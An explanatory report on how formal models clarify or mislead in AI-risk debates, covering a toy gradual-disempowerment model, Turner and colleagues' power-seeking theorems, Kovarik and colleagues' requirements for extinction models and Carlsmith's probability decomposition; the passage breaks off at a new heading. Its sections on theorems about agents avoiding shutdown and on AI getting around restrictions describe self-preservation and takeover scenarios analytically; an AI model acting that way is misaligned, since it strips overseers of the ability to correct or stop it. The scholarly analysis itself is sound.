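# Formal models of society in arguments about AI risk: when they clarify and when they mislead

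## What is a formal model of a society, and what can it do for an argument?

A formal model is a set of explicit assumptions, written as equations or code, from which someone derives conclusions. Epidemiologists use formal models to study how a disease spreads, and economists use them to study growth and unemployment. People also use them throughout the debate over AI risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe or that humans lose control over the direction of society. Some multiply a series of probabilities, while others extend trends in computing power or write equations for an economy in which machines do the research. Readers tend to remember the resulting date or percentage but forget the assumptions behind it.

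In a simple model of an epidemic, each sick person might infect two others. That number is a parameter, a value the modeller chooses. The modeller also decides whether people who recover can fall ill again, and whether everyone meets everyone else or only their neighbours. These are structural assumptions, which are choices about which factors the model includes, how they connect and what shape a curve has. They often affect the result more than the parameters do. For example, the outbreak ends if recovery brings lasting immunity, but the disease can persist indefinitely if it doesn't. A toy model is a formal model kept deliberately simple, to show how one mechanism works without matching a real case in detail.

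People who distrust formal models and prefer to argue in words are still using models, according to Joshua Epstein's *Why Model?* (2008). Anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is running an implicit model, with hidden assumptions that nobody has checked for consistency. When critics ask Epstein, who builds computer simulations of societies, "Can you validate your model?", he asks whether they can validate theirs. Writing an assumption down lets other people change it, rerun the model and see what happens, though it does not make the assumption true.

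### Four jobs for a model

Epstein lists sixteen reasons to build a model besides prediction, the purpose most people expect. A model can explain an event, guide data collection, show the core dynamics of a process, suggest analogies or raise new questions. It can also put bounds on the plausible outcomes and show which uncertainties matter most. In policy, it can show trade-offs, help identify options in a crisis and discipline the discussion. Researchers can use it to test how robust an accepted theory is, or to show that conventional wisdom conflicts with the data. People can also use models to train practitioners, educate the public, encourage a scientific habit of mind, and show that something apparently simple is complex, or the reverse.

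Four uses of formal models matter most in arguments about AI, and each has its own test. The most familiar is forecasting a quantity, such as the year in which AI systems will reach some level of skill. A forecast is tested against new data. Data the modeller already had are a poor test, because the modeller can keep adjusting the model until it fits them.

Even a very simple model can show that an outcome is possible. Around 1970 the economist Thomas Schelling laid out two kinds of counters on a board and moved a counter whenever fewer than about a third of its neighbours were of its own kind. The counters sorted into largely separate blocks. This result refutes the claim that only strong prejudice can segregate a city, but it doesn't establish what segregated any particular city.

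A model can also yield a consequence that nobody had noticed. Epstein's example is James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Physicists deduced from the equations that radio waves should exist, and only then went looking for them. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) provides a social example. In its model, automation shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, which makes a workers' revolt more likely. A government that serves the owners can restrain automation, placate workers with public goods, or repress them. Placating them becomes more expensive as automation advances, because workers with a larger grievance require a larger transfer. Repression costs a fixed share of output, so it becomes the cheaper option as automation advances. A government that represses workers can then allow still more automation.

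Acemoglu and colleagues believe this mutual reinforcement is a new result. It has exceptions, chiefly when the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive, and it depends on the assumption that repression has a fixed cost. They defend this assumption by arguing that a state needs an army and trained security forces before it can repress anyone. A reader who thinks that each new wave of layoffs makes a country more expensive to police can see that this is the assumption to dispute.

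The last use of a formal model is to locate a disagreement. Two people who disagree about a conclusion may find, once they share a set of equations, that they differ over one number or one connection between variables. The equations need not be accurate for this, as long as both people accept them as a fair statement of the dispute.

A model's success at one of these jobs is no evidence that it will succeed at another. Epstein points out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes but doesn't predict when the next one will strike. Schelling's board would likewise be useless for forecasting who will move house next year. Problems arise when someone builds a model to show that something is possible and someone else, or the same author a few pages later, cites it as a forecast. The economist Paul Pfleiderer describes one version of this problem, calling a model a "chameleon" when people apply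 its conclusions to the real world despite its doubtful assumptions.

### A worked example: gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without machines suddenly seizing power. Part of their argument is that governments have a reason to heed people because they depend on people's work and the taxes it yields. If AI does the work and brings in the revenue, that reason weakens and governments respond less to their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this situation to that of states that depend on oil, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, also counts large-scale automation of labour among the main threats to democracy.

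Writing the argument as equations reveals a gap that is easy to miss in words. The toy model below is an illustration made for this report. Kulveit and colleagues did not propose it, and its numbers don't describe any real country.

Let L be labour's share of state revenue, in percent, and let I be citizens' influence on a scale from 0 (the government ignores them) to 100 (it does what they want). Time passes in steps of, say, five years. The most direct translation is that influence follows labour's share, closing half the gap at every step:

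new I = I + 0.5 × (L − I)

We can call this the follower model, and L is set from outside it. If both quantities start at 80 and a wave of automation cuts L to 30, influence drops to 55, then 43, then 36. If new kinds of work then bring L back to 80, influence climbs to 58, then 69, and on towards 80. Influence recovers whenever L does, however far it has fallen. Replacing 0.5 with 0.1 only slows the fall and the recovery.

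Now add a feedback. Automation takes 20 points off labour's share at every step, and citizens use what influence they have to win some of it back, perhaps through limits on automation or support for new kinds of work. Each point of influence wins back 0.4 points:

new L = L − 20 + 0.4 × I

L cannot go below 0 or above its old level of 80, and both equations use the previous step's values. In this feedback model, low influence makes labour's share fall faster. The two forces cancel when influence is 50, the break-even level. The table compares a run of the follower model, with L restored at step 3, to two runs of the feedback model that differ only in the size of the initial shock. Figures are rounded.

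| Step | Follower model: L | I | Feedback model, L cut to 40: L | I | Feedback model, L cut to 30: L | I |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| 1 | 30 | 55 | 52 | 60 | 42 | 55 |
| 2 | 30 | 43 | 56 | 56 | 44 | 49 |
| 3 | 80 | 36 | 58 | 56 | 43 | 46 |
| 4 | 80 | 58 | 61 | 57 | 42 | 45 |
| 5 | 80 | 69 | 64 | 59 | 40 | 43 |
| 8 | 80 | 79 | 78 | 68 | 30 | 37 |
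| 12 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 0 | 16 |

The society in the feedback model recovers after a cut to 40 but declines to zero after a cut to 30. The tipping point is about 34.

In the run that ends in collapse, labour's share first rises from 30 to 44, because citizens still hold influence left over from before the shock. An observer at step 2 would report a recovery. Reversing the collapse also takes a higher labour share than preventing it. Before the collapse, with influence at 80, a labour share of 35 was enough for the society to recover. Once both quantities have reached zero, an outside rescue has to raise labour's share to about 77, or the society collapses again.

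*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people lose meaningful influence, and they permanently lose any realistic means of restoring it. The follower model meets only the first. In the feedback model, losing influence erodes the means of restoring it. Both models are compatible with the claim that states that need labour less will respond less to citizens, so a reader can accept that claim without knowing whether the loss is reversible. Anyone who writes the equations must decide whether to include the feedback. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback loops and call the outcome permanent, so their full case needs something like the feedback model.

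Policy advice also depends on which model is chosen. *Position* urges governments to tax AI usage before they lose all incentive to do so. The advice to act early follows from the feedback model but not from the follower model, where a late repair restores influence as fully as an early one. The tax also has a drawback in the toy model. Its revenue does not come from labour, so it lowers L unless it slows automation enough to compensate.

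Sensitivity analysis, which means changing a model's inputs or structure to see how far the output moves, can show how much of this depends on the invented numbers. Halving both the 20 and the 0.4 only moves the tipping point after a shock from 34 to 41. Reducing only the pull of automation, from 20 points a step to 12, lowers the break-even level from 50 to 30, and the society then survives any shock that leaves labour with more than about 4 percent of revenue. If the pull is raised above 32 points, labour's share declines from the start, even without a shock. The outcome depends on how strongly automation pulls compared with how strongly citizens push back, which nobody has measured.

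If a model includes nothing that can reverse a decline, it rules out recovery from the start. The workshop paper *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models the capacity of human institutions to contest AI decisions. Each year the main equation multiplies that capacity by one minus two losses, one from delegating decisions to AI and one from disuse. Neither loss can be negative, so capacity can hold steady or fall but never rise. Sahoo reports that standard safeguards delay the point of no return from about 18 years to about 25 without changing the endpoint. The equation makes this result almost unavoidable, because even a safeguard that removes nine tenths of the losses leaves a steady percentage loss, which eventually takes capacity towards zero. Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under a package of reforms, but the printed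 equation has no term that could produce a recovery. The paper draws its two loss rates, 8 and 9 percent a year, from research on outsourcing and skill loss, and tests a range of values for each. Varying the rates does not test the assumption that capacity can never rise, which drives the result.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the corresponding objection in words, that all the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario reinforces the decline. Jedlička expects people to notice what is happening, organise and resist. In the feedback model resistance weakens as influence falls, whereas Jedlička's view allows it to strengthen, in which case labour's share might settle at a middle level instead of collapsing. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the threat of revolt also grows as workers lose ground, though the government usually ends up responding with force.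 The general disagreement between pessimists and sceptics thus narrows to whether people resist more or less strongly as they lose influence, which historians and political scientists could study.

The follower equation is also open to challenge. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) warns that democracy may be in danger where workers own little of the capital, but gives Norway as a counterexample, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. Norway shows that a state can draw heavily on resource wealth and still answer to its voters. It was a democracy before it found oil, so perhaps existing institutions, for which the toy model has no variable, can sustain influence when labour's share falls.

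### Three families of model

Most of the well-known models of AI risk belong to one of three families. In the first, an author splits a catastrophe into stages, estimates the probability of each stage given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities, much as Frank Drake did in 1961 for alien civilisations. The structural choice is the list of stages. The second family consists of forecasts based on the computing power that developers use to train AI systems. The forecaster estimates how much would be enough for some ability and projects when developers will have it, so the forecast depends heavily on the shape of the projected curve. The third family, growth and race models, is the most similar to the toy model above, because its quantities affect one another over time. Growth models describe how output or research speeds up as AI takes over part of the work, and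 their results are sensitive to how easily one input, such as computing power, can replace another, such as human researchers. In race models, companies or countries decide how much safety to give up for speed, and the modeller has to specify what each of them knows and what it gains by finishing first.

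## When does a result about an invented world apply to the real one?

The feedback model of gradual disempowerment has a tipping point at a labour share of about 34 percent. This result follows from the model's two equations and does not, by itself, establish anything about a real country. A derivation shows only that the conclusion is true if the assumptions are, and every model of a society includes assumptions that its author knows are false. This one, for instance, assumes that governments adjust their attention to citizens in five-year steps. Anyone who applies the result to a real country therefore also needs to argue that it still holds despite the false assumptions. People usually make this argument in ordinary prose, and sometimes they don't make it at all.

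### Predictions, credible worlds and robustness

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), the economist Milton Friedman argued that we should trust a theory if it predicts well, however unrealistic its assumptions are. For example, a theory that assumes expert billiard players calculate the geometry of their shots will predict those shots, even though the players don't do these calculations.

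Friedman's advice to judge a model by its predictions works for billiards because observers can watch thousands of shots. The philosopher Daniel Hausman compared the advice to buying a used car after a road test, without looking under the bonnet. The test shows how the car performs on similar roads, but a buyer who plans to cross a desert should look at the engine. Arguments about AI risk are mostly about conditions in which no model has been tested. Friedman's standard suits a forecast of next year's test scores, but it is little use for a model of what happens once machines run most of the economy, because nobody has a record of such a situation to compare with the predictions.

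Robert Sugden, also an economist, noticed that theorists often persuade people without predicting anything. Thomas Schelling's model doesn't predict what will happen on any particular street, yet it persuades readers that mild preferences about neighbours help to segregate real cities. Sugden's *Credible Worlds* (2000) explains this as a kind of induction. Someone who finds a pattern in several cities expects to find it in the next one. Schelling's board is an invented city, and readers extend its pattern to real cities if it strikes them as a place that could exist, as the setting of a good novel does. This is a fair description of how people reason about models, but it means that the inference depends heavily on what the reader finds believable. Most people can draw on experience of having neighbours when they judge Schelling's model, but nobody has lived alongside an agent far more capable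 than any human, so people have little experience to help them judge whether a model of one is credible.

Robustness analysis relies less on intuition. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that each simplify it differently. If they all give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any single simplification. In Levins's phrase, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The philosopher Michael Weisberg later described the procedure in more detail. A researcher collects models that agree on a result, finds the structure they share, and states that if a system has that structure, the result follows. The researcher then checks how far conditions can vary before the result fails. Sensitivity analysis on a single model is a modest version of this. One of Weisberg's examples is the mathematician Vito Volterra's finding that a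 poison that kills both a predator and its prey increases the number of prey relative to predators. Models that differ in many details give this result, as long as the predators live off the prey and hold its numbers down.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that such agreement may prove very little. If one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is also true. But usually every model is false, and the agreement may come from a false assumption they share. Someone could rerun the feedback model with a hundred different speeds and shock sizes and find a tipping point in most of the runs. Every run would still include the assumption that citizens push back less as they lose influence, which Jedlička disputes. Weisberg's version of the method can answer much of this objection because it uses agreement to find out which shared assumption produces the result, but the evidence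 for that assumption has to come from observing the world.

### How a model escapes inspection

*Chameleons* (Pfleiderer 2020) examines how people come to believe models without good reason. It begins with a harmless kind, the "bookshelf model", which shows what follows from a set of assumptions and can stay on the shelf until other economists have a use for it. Before anyone uses the model to explain a bank or advise a government, it should pass through a filter of real-world knowledge. This means checking whether its assumptions are close enough to what people already know and whether it leaves out something that obviously matters. The filter often requires no new data, and a model that fails it can go back on the shelf.

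A chameleon is a model that gets around the filter. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes Pfleiderer's description of how this happens. An author Q derives a result X. Other people write "Q shows that X", which is short for "Q shows that X follows from certain assumptions". After a while, some of them treat X as a plausible statement about the world. If a sceptic attacks the assumptions, defenders reply that all models have unrealistic assumptions, so nobody should judge a model by them. They may also reply that X is an empirical matter, and that everyone must take it seriously until tests reject it. Pfleiderer's list of bad defences also includes mathematical elegance, the need to keep a model solvable, and the claim that an assumption is standard in the literature. These may justify building a model in a certain way, but they don't make X more believable.

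The filter matters more because theorists can choose assumptions with the answer in mind. Pfleiderer calls this theoretical cherry-picking, by analogy with reporting only the data that suit a conclusion. A skilled modeller with enough freedom can derive almost anything, so the existence of a model that yields X is weak evidence for X. For example, the economists Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz derived that high leverage is optimal for banks in a model without taxes, deposit insurance or conflicts of interest. Even if the derivation is flawless, a regulator could not safely act on it, because deposit insurance and conflicts of interest are a large part of why regulators worry about bank debt.

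Treating a model as "innocent until proven guilty" is especially easy in arguments about AI catastrophe, because the decisive test may come too late to be useful. This defence protects reassuring models as well as alarming ones. The filter can still identify some doubtful assumptions without such a test, or any data on AI. For example, Sahoo's equation allows institutions to lose capacity but never regain it, which looks doubtful because some countries have rebuilt their courts.

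### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have long argued that a highly capable machine would resist shutdown whatever its goal, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the machine keeps running. Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun reply that this projects human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute with proofs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

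Their agent moves through a finite set of states, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on total reward. For example, a robot at a fork can go left and switch off for good, or go right and settle permanently in room A or room B. Only its average reward over the very long run counts. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three end states, and "off" receives the 3 in only two of them. In the other four, the best policy goes right. With 99 rooms instead of two, and 100 different rewards, "off" receives the highest reward in one arrangement out of a hundred.

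The theorems generalise this count to every way of reshuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. If the options down one path include a copy of the options down another, then under certain conditions at least as many reshufflings favour the first path as favour the second. Programmers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so for most reshufflings a long-run optimal agent avoids it. By the same reasoning, most reward functions for *Pac-Man* favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's actual score.

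"Power" here is a technical term for, roughly, how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. The link between power and optimal behaviour is not true by definition, since Turner and colleagues give a small environment in which moving towards more power is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) disputes the inference from the theorems to existential risk, not the mathematics. The argument for that risk requires that a wide range of agents would pursue some value so far that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent can want these things without pursuing them that far. Thorstad, for example, has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if guaranteed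 to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An agent that regards shutdown as the best outcome could even seek power, in the technical sense, by shutting itself down.

Thorstad also objects to weighting all reward functions equally, whether or not a designer would choose them. Suppose someone can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If the true moral values of these four acts were reshuffled among them, helping would usually not come out on top, but this is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her. The theorems also assume that the agent simply maximises reward. Thorstad finds this odd for a machine supposedly clever enough to defeat humanity, since such a machine might be able to weigh the reasons for accepting shutdown.

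One objection replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Perhaps a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and ignore how many there are. In that case, counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the shutdown result loses its support too. Or perhaps the agent would go to Dreamland, which would give designers an easy way to retire a dangerous machine. Similarly, if the robot at the fork had 198 different ways of being off and 99 rooms to choose from, the odds would shift to two to one in favour of off. The result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, which is a structural assumption.

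A defender of the theorems can answer that Dreamland works only if the agent cares about the differences between dreams, and that designers may fail to make a machine care about the right things. Turner and colleagues make a similar point. They grant that designers will try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. This is the best reply to Thorstad and may well be correct, but it is a claim about engineering that the theorems don't establish. Thorstad answers that someone has to argue for it.

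Later work has the weakness that Orzack and Sober described. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to decision-makers that need not be optimal, which removes one unrealistic assumption. But their conclusion is still about "most" settings of a parameter, so the agreement between the two papers is not evidence about the settings designers will choose.

The remaining result is more modest but still useful. A machine needs no human instincts to have a reason to avoid shutdown, so LeCun's objection does not settle the matter. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power, yet they also write that "average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". Here "generally" means for most ways of reshuffling the rewards in the model. A reader who quotes the sentence as a forecast is applying the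 result to the real world without checking whether the model's assumptions hold there.

### How rich must a model of extinction be?

If small environments can't support the risk argument, someone might build a richer one. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines what it would have to contain. In the paper's opening example, Alice has pointed a rocket at the Moon and expects it to land there. Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model with a stationary Moon can't test Bob's objection, however accurate it is otherwise, but a crude two-dimensional model with a moving Moon might. Similarly, the follower model of disempowerment can't test a claim about feedback because it doesn't include any.

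Kovarik and colleagues examine the argument that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an arbitrarily powerful AI pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether the argument is right. Each step of the argument relies on some feature of the world, and a model without that feature cannot test the step.

| Step in the argument | What a model must contain | An environment that lacks it |
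| --- | --- | --- |
| People can't specify their values exactly | Concepts such as "human" or "harm" that are not basic building blocks | A game with one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm" |
| A wrongly specified goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its surroundings | Almost everything can be changed or dismantled | An online conference venue full of inert objects |
| Extreme disruption kills everyone | Outcomes that represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst event is a crash |
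| A powerful agent gets around restrictions | At least one of these: other agents that react flexibly, self-copying, restrictions located inside the world, or effects the designer didn't know about | A model of the Earth built inside *Minecraft* |

Two conditions apply whatever the argument. First, the modeller must at least have tried to represent the real phenomenon, a condition that resembles Pfleiderer's filter. The rules of chess are an accurate model of chess, but someone who uses them as a metaphor for medieval war can't claim that they model the war accurately. Second, a rigorous proof requires that a team of outstanding experts could find near-optimal strategies in the model and show that they are near-optimal. This is possible for some versions of poker but not for the real world.

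The two demands conflict, because every feature in the table makes a model harder to solve. Experiments can't easily replace the model, since a direct test may require building the dangerous system. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real. Sceptics therefore can't treat the lack of a rigorous model as evidence of safety, and a proof based on a model that leaves out half the argument doesn't establish the pessimists' case.

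Kovarik and colleagues show that their conditions rule out many familiar environments, but it remains a conjecture that every model meeting the conditions is unsolvable. The best reply is their own suggestion to split the question into parts and study each with a manageable model. The power-seeking theorems could then model the second step, the incentive to disrupt.

The parts of the argument are hard to join. In the first step, designers try to state human values and end up with goals that are slightly wrong. In their theorem, Turner and colleagues count every reshuffling of rewards equally, including absurd ones. To apply the theorem to the goals from the first step, someone would have to show that near misses behave like typical reshufflings. Another option is to use a simulation that nobody can solve exactly. Kovarik and colleagues accept that this could be a useful testbed, but its results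 would have to pass the same filter as any others.

### Do equations persuade by themselves?

None of this would matter much if readers examined equations as critically as prose. Eriksson (2012) tested whether they do in *The nonsense math effect*. He recruited 200 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All of them reported having a postgraduate degree, mostly a master's, and experience reading research. Each read two abstracts from well-cited papers, one on food-sharing among foragers and one on how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random, that presented an equation as a mathematical model of "sequential effects". The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in either abstract.

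The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average. The effect varied by field:

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the added equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Only the last two figures are statistically distinguishable from zero, and 16 people are too few to show much about medicine. The average advantage of the added equation was small compared with its standard deviation of 21 points across participants. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson suspects that a lack of mathematical training explains the pattern but did not test this. The equation was also nonsense, so the experiment didn't test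 how readers treat a relevant model with doubtful assumptions, which is the usual case in debates about AI.

Attempts to repeat related findings have had mixed results. A 2014 study by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that trivial graphs and formulas made people believe more strongly that a drug worked. Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, re-examined the claim about charts but did not test formulas. The project's page at Aviz, a research group, describes four experiments that together suggest the chart helped people understand how well the drug worked. Eriksson also cites a study in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of behaviour more satisfying to non-experts. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, found that undergraduates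 gave their highest ratings to good explanations without the neuroscience. Eriksson's result is therefore best read as a single suggestive experiment.

Even a field whose researchers are trained in mathematics may be misled by it. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) argues that extra equations, even ones that are hard to decipher, tend to convince reviewers of a paper's technical depth. Its evidence consists of examples. In one, an author of the paper admits to having published a theorem with little bearing on the algorithm it accompanied. Another is the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. That paper includes a convergence theorem for convex problems, in which any local minimum is also the global one, but it is mainly about non-convex problems.

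## What does multiplying conditional probabilities show about AI risk?

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake needed an agenda for a small meeting about the search for alien civilisations. He took the question of how many civilisations in our galaxy are sending out signals we could detect, and split it into seven factors:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of suitable stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of them with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The fraction of habitable planets on which life appears is f_l, the fraction of those on which intelligence evolves is f_i, and the fraction of those whose inhabitants build detectable technology is f_c. L is the number of years they keep transmitting. Astronomers have since measured some of these factors fairly well, but others are still guesses because Earth is the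 only planet known to have life.

People who estimate AI risk in the same way usually work with probabilities throughout, and rely on the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds for any number of events in any order, so nobody can refute a Drake-style decomposition by objecting to the multiplication.

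However, each probability in the product must be conditional on all the earlier events. Suppose a kitchen lamp and a hall lamp are each out on one evening in a hundred, usually because of a power cut. If the kitchen lamp is out, that suggests a power cut, so the chance that the hall lamp is out too might be 80%. The chance that both are out is then 1% × 80%, or 0.8%. Treating the two failures as unrelated would give 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, which is 80 times smaller.

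The product of the conditional probabilities is exact if every factor is right, but people may misjudge the numbers or choose stages that are hard to think about separately. They may also leave out other routes to the same outcome, in which case the product underestimates the outcome's probability.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known decomposition of AI risk is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces what human civilisation could become. These systems make plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy.

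Carlsmith assigns a 65% probability to such systems being possible and affordable by 2070. If they are, he gives an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build them, because planning and understanding the world are useful for so many tasks. Most of the remaining 20% covers a future in which collections of specialised programs do those tasks instead.

The next premise is that safe systems will be much harder to build than systems that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith gives this 40%, partly because he expects testing to expose many faults and companies that release dangerous products to face lawsuits and regulation. If the premise is true, he puts 65% on power-seeking that does more than a trillion dollars of damage. That is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is still far short of humanity losing power. If that happens,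 he puts 40% on the power-seeking growing until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. He is 95% confident that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%. He calls his numbers unstable and says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Using low values for every premise gives about 0.1%, and using high values gives about 40%. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, in a note that gave no new probabilities for the premises. Readers therefore can't tell which premise he had changed his mind about, though showing this is one of the main reasons to break an estimate into premises.

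Two reviewers, Nate Soares and the forecaster Eli Lifland, assigned their own probabilities to the same premises. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned of AI catastrophe, gave his in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021).

| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
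| Such systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| Power-seeking does a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| It disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 30% | 69% |

Both reviewers disagree with Carlsmith most on the same two premises, how hard it is to build safe systems and whether serious damage would lead to disempowerment. They disagree with him much less about when the technology will arrive.

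Carlsmith's shorter version of the argument shows the same pattern. It has three premises: the systems are feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build (35%), and unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). Soares gives these 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Changing only his feasibility estimate to Carlsmith's would lower the result only to 59%. Changing only his estimate for the difficulty of safety would lower it to 28%, and changing only his estimate for catastrophe would lower it to 16%.

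Soares and Carlsmith could therefore argue about something more specific than the total. Soares thinks few AI systems will be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, so the world probably won't get a warning on that scale. If it does, he expects people to waste it. He cites the coronavirus pandemic, which cost trillions of dollars and which he predicted would not even lead governments to ban risky research on viruses. In replies printed with the review, Carlsmith calls this example fairly compelling but points to the strong public reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He also says he is thinking of revising his 40% for disempowerment, because a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage may be much closer to losing control than he had assumed.

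In this case, the formal model successfully located the disagreement. By contrast, Rob Bensinger, another MIRI employee, objected to the final probability in a comment on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). He noted that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen, which he found far too confident. He may be right, but an objection to the final probability gives the other side little to answer, and Bensinger himself worried that it was rude to make one without challenging specific premises.

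### The multiple-stage fallacy

Bensinger suspected that the method had produced the low number. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had already named the problem in *The multiple stage fallacy*, which warns against listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, multiplying them and trusting the small number that results. According to Yudkowsky, people who do this tend to make several mistakes at once. The first, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is to multiply absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones. People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, so each extra stage pushes the answer down. And they forget that the outcome could happen even if one of the stages doesn't.

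Yudkowsky's example is "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six hurdles between Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance of clearing each. Multiplying six probabilities of 50% gives 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

This doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things happen. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on a website for explaining technical ideas, offers a better test, using Trump's odds partway through the race. By late March 2016 he had passed four of the six stages. Silver's factors for the last two implied a 25% chance from there, while prediction markets gave him 75%, according to the article. Traders had seen the winter's results and Silver had not, but a conditional probability is supposed to allow for that. A candidate who has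 survived months of scrutiny and won early primaries is probably strong, and Silver needed to picture that candidate when he chose the later probabilities.

Grindley reports in *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right* that Silver later wrote that his team "made a big mistake". Grindley adds that Silver had not based his early dismissal of Trump on the numbers, so the calculation put a precise figure on a hunch he already had.

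Soares makes the same criticism of Carlsmith. He argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each stage about 50%, so the final probability for n stages will be near 1 in 2^n whatever the argument is about. This is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares recommends making the later probabilities more extreme, because if the first few steps of a story have come true, whatever caused them is likely to make the next ones come true as well.

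If the number of premises kept Carlsmith's estimate low, the estimate should rise when he cuts six premises to three, but it stays near 5%. This is weak evidence in his favour, because he deliberately made the versions consistent and admits he had got used to thinking in six steps. Soares's estimate falls, as he predicted, from 77% with three premises to 69% with six. But those 8 points are a small part of the gap between 5% and 77%, most of which comes from the two men's different beliefs about AI and governments.

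Carlsmith had anticipated the charge, and answered that using fewer premises, or guessing the conclusion directly, can hide how many conditions the conclusion requires. In his replies to Soares, he gives an example that does require many: the prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Anyone who refuses to break that prediction into its conditions will overestimate its probability. He thinks the skill lies in finding the number of conditions an argument actually has. If one underlying cause affects several stages, it should become a premise itself. For example, a forecaster in 2015 could have asked how likely it was that Trump was an unusually effective campaigner, and then estimated his chances if he was and if he wasn't.

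Experienced forecasters also break questions into stages. In the discussion of Carlsmith's draft, Gregory Lewis wrote that people forecasting world events tend to overestimate the chance of something dramatic, so working through the steps usually corrects their estimates downwards. He had never used more than four steps himself. His account gives a reason why a lower estimate after decomposition might be an improvement, though whether experiments support the practice is a separate question.

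### Ways to fail and ways to survive

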